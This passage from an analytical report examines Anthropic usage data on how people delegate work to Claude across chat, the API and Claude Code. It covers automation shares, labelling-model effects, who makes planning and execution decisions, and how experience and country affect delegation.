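The last directive figure is an estimate. Feedback loops made up about 12% of conversations among both newer and long-standing users, which leaves about 32 of the 44 points for directive use.

The first sample has two sets of figures because some conversations fit none of the five patterns. Handa and colleagues' 43% and 57% add up to 100%, whereas Anthropic's January 2026 figures of 41% and 56% add up to 97%. Excluding the other 3% gives 41 ÷ 97 ≈ 42% and 56 ÷ 97 ≈ 58%, which match the original figures within rounding. August's 49% is therefore comparable with the 41% figure, not the 43%.

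In March 2025, Anthropic found the balance "essentially unchanged", although learning had risen from about 23% to 28% of conversations. By August, directive use was 12 percentage points above its first measured level, mainly displacing task iteration and learning, and automation had the larger share for the first time. Appel and colleagues found the increase across a wide range of occupational categories, so a change in the mix of tasks does not explain it.

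Automation's lead over augmentation in August probably depended on which model did the labelling. When Appel and colleagues reran the labelling with the older Sonnet 3.7, automation's share was 45% instead of 49%. At 45%, automation could have led only if more than 10% of conversations fit neither category, and with Sonnet 4 only 3.9% did. Directive use still rose significantly with the older model, so that increase was not just an effect of changing models.

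The drop in November is just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic had changed the labelling model again and automation fell by four points, the same as the difference between the two models in August. The company says such effects tend to be modest, and it sees an underlying trend toward automation that the August spike exaggerated. But the net increase over 14 months, from 41% to 44%, is smaller than the effect of changing the model once, so the chat data are weak evidence for any lasting trend.

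### Automation in the API

API traffic is much more automated than chat. In August 2025, Appel and colleagues classified 77% of API records as automation and 12% as augmentation. Automation was more common than augmentation for 97% of tasks in the API, compared with 47% in chat. A company's software typically sends Claude the background it needs and passes the result to a customer or another program, so there may be nobody for Claude to collaborate with.

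The way Anthropic samples the API probably exaggerates the difference. Claude labels each call on its own, so five calls that a developer makes to refine a web page may look like five separate instructions. In chat, Claude would see the whole exchange and could label it task iteration.

In November, about three-quarters of API records still counted as automation, and 64% were directive. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that API automation had "decreased sharply", with no figure in the main text, and that augmentation had increased only slightly. Most of the share that automation lost must therefore have gone to records that fit neither group.

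Claude Code's growth is a likely reason for the fall in automation. Many of its calls come from the middle of a job, when Claude may be reading a file or running a test, and it may be hard to tell from the record of such a call how the person is working. The fall is therefore poor evidence that businesses have started to collaborate more with Claude.

Automation also differs from autonomy, which Anthropic began measuring in its January 2026 report. Autonomy is the amount of decision-making a user leaves to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but involves little autonomy, because Claude has few decisions to make. API customers gave Claude less autonomy on average than chat users did, even though their use was more automated. In chat, average autonomy rose from 3.38 to 3.41 between November and February, according to Business Data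 Solutions, while automation fell by a point.

### From fixing code to writing it

In 2025, coding requests in chat shifted from fixing code toward writing new code. Between the first sample and August, tasks that created new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of all conversations, while debugging and error correction fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. The ratio of debugging to new-code conversations fell from almost 4:1 to about 1.5:1.

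Appel and colleagues suggest that more reliable models let users spend less time fixing problems and more time creating things. The figures support this only loosely, because most of the growth in new code came from one O\*NET task that also covers changes to old code. That task, "write new programs or modify existing programs", rose from 1.5% to 4.9%.

Some debugging tasks gained share. Diagnosing and resolving hardware and software problems rose from 1.6% to 2.5%, and one of two nearly identical tasks about correcting software errors rose while the other fell. A new classifying model could easily move conversations between such similar tasks. The researchers also counted only tasks whose share had changed by at least 0.2 percentage points, which leaves out coding tasks that stayed about the same.

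Data from Claude Code show a larger shift away from repair. In a study published in June 2026, Anthropic found that fixing broken code fell from 33% of Claude Code sessions in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together doubled from about 10% to 20%.

Part of this shift may come from people using the agent for more kinds of work, which would lower the share of repair sessions even if their number stayed the same. An agent that tests its own code may also fix mistakes as it builds, so the user doesn't need a separate repair session. The smaller share of repair sessions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Claude is making fewer mistakes.

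### How much coders hand over

In its April 2025 study, Anthropic compared delegation in chat and in Claude Code. It analysed 500,000 coding interactions from one week and gave the two products equal weight.

| Pattern | Coding on Claude.ai | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| Feedback loop | 21.3% | 35.8% |
| All automation | 49% | 79% |

Within chat, the same study found software work more automated than other work, but only because of feedback loops. Feedback loops were 18.3 percentage points more common in software chats than in other chats. Directive use was 11.2 points less common, at 27.5% of software chats, which implies about 39% of other chats. If feedback loops counted as collaboration, coding would be one of the less delegated uses of chat.

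This changes with Claude Code, where directive use alone accounted for 43.8% of conversations, more than in either kind of chat. But the study compared different users as well as different products. Claude Code was new, and startup work made up 32.9% of its conversations, nearly 20 points more than on Claude.ai. Developers at startups may have been more willing to delegate work whatever product they used.

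#### Who makes the decisions

A session can be highly automated even if the user makes the important choices. Anthropic's June 2026 study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each Claude Code session and attribute each to Claude or the user. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions covered details such as which files to change and what code to write.

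Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. For example, a shop owner might decide to let customers reset their passwords by email, and Claude would decide how to store the reset codes and which files to edit.

Claude did more between prompts when users left more of the decisions to it. It took about eight actions per prompt when users kept more than 80% of execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of planning decisions.

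These figures probably understate delegation across all of Claude Code, because the study excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. When a program starts the agent automatically, there may be no person to make decisions during the job.

#### The same work in two products

In its June 2026 Index report, Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions scored an average of 0.37 points higher on the five-point autonomy scale than chat and Cowork conversations. For scripts and code snippets alone, the gap was 0.53 points.

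About a third of the overall gap came from differences in what people were producing. The other two-thirds arose because people delegated the same tasks more in Claude Code. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one took a single prompt.

Claude Code users also chose more capable models. Opus, Anthropic's most powerful model class at the time, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 points remained. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model, though people who prefer to delegate may be more likely to choose Claude Code.

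### Why delegation changes

Appel and colleagues considered three explanations for the rise in directive use up to August 2025: better models, users learning to delegate, and a changing user base. They stressed that the first two could affect workers very differently. If better models automate more tasks, workers who do those tasks are at greater risk of displacement. If delegation is a skill that people learn, workers who adapt well could be in greater demand and earn higher wages.

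Better models could explain the rise in delegation in August, since users make fewer corrections when the first answer is good. They do not explain why delegation in chat fell in November, unless other changes outweighed them. In January 2026 Anthropic suggested that new features had encouraged collaboration. These included file creation, persistent memory and Skills, which let users customise workflows. Anthropic did not test this, but the comparison with Claude Code makes it plausible that a product's design affects how people work.

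#### Experienced users delegate less in chat

In February 2026, Anthropic found that experienced Claude.ai users delegated less than newer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if people learned to delegate with practice. Among people who had joined at least six months earlier, 29.4% of conversations were directive, compared with 38.1% among newer users. The experienced group did more task iteration (28.2% versus 24.5%) and asked for more explanations.

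Claude also rated experienced users' conversations successful about five percentage points more often than those of less experienced users, and about three points more often when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that these findings count against its earlier hypothesis that sophisticated users would automate more. People may learn with practice when staying involved helps.

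But early adopters may always have worked differently, and dissatisfied users may have left. Some experienced programmers may also have switched to Claude Code for tasks they wanted to delegate, while still using chat for more collaborative ones.

Expertise in the subject has a different effect inside Claude Code, where a prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions in the June 2026 study, compared with five for a novice. An expert here is someone who knows the task well, such as an accountant who can say exactly which rules a script must enforce, even if they have never programmed. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41% (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), far less than the raw difference. Knowing a task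 well may make it easier to give an agent instructions it can follow for longer.

#### New users and new countries

Newer users delegate more, so an influx of them should raise automation in chat, but probably only slightly. If their share of conversations rose from 30% to 50%, the 8.7-point gap in directive use would add about 1.7 points to the total (0.2 × 8.7), compared with the 12-point jump up to August. Automation also slipped in February 2026, when Anthropic's advertising was bringing in many first-time users.

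In August 2025, delegation was also less common in countries with higher use per person, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for differences in the tasks people brought. Each one-unit increase in their usage index was associated with about three percentage points less automation, and the index explained 39% of the remaining variation between countries. The researchers suggest that cultural and economic factors may be responsible, or that early adopters in each country may tend to automate more.

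Coding's move from chat to Claude Code could increase delegation overall without increasing it in chat. In April 2025, software conversations on Claude.ai were automated only about seven percentage points more often than other conversations. If coding's share of chats fell from 37% to 30%, automation in chat would therefore fall by only about half a point. But the programmers who moved would be switching from a product where 49% of conversations were automated to one where 79% were.
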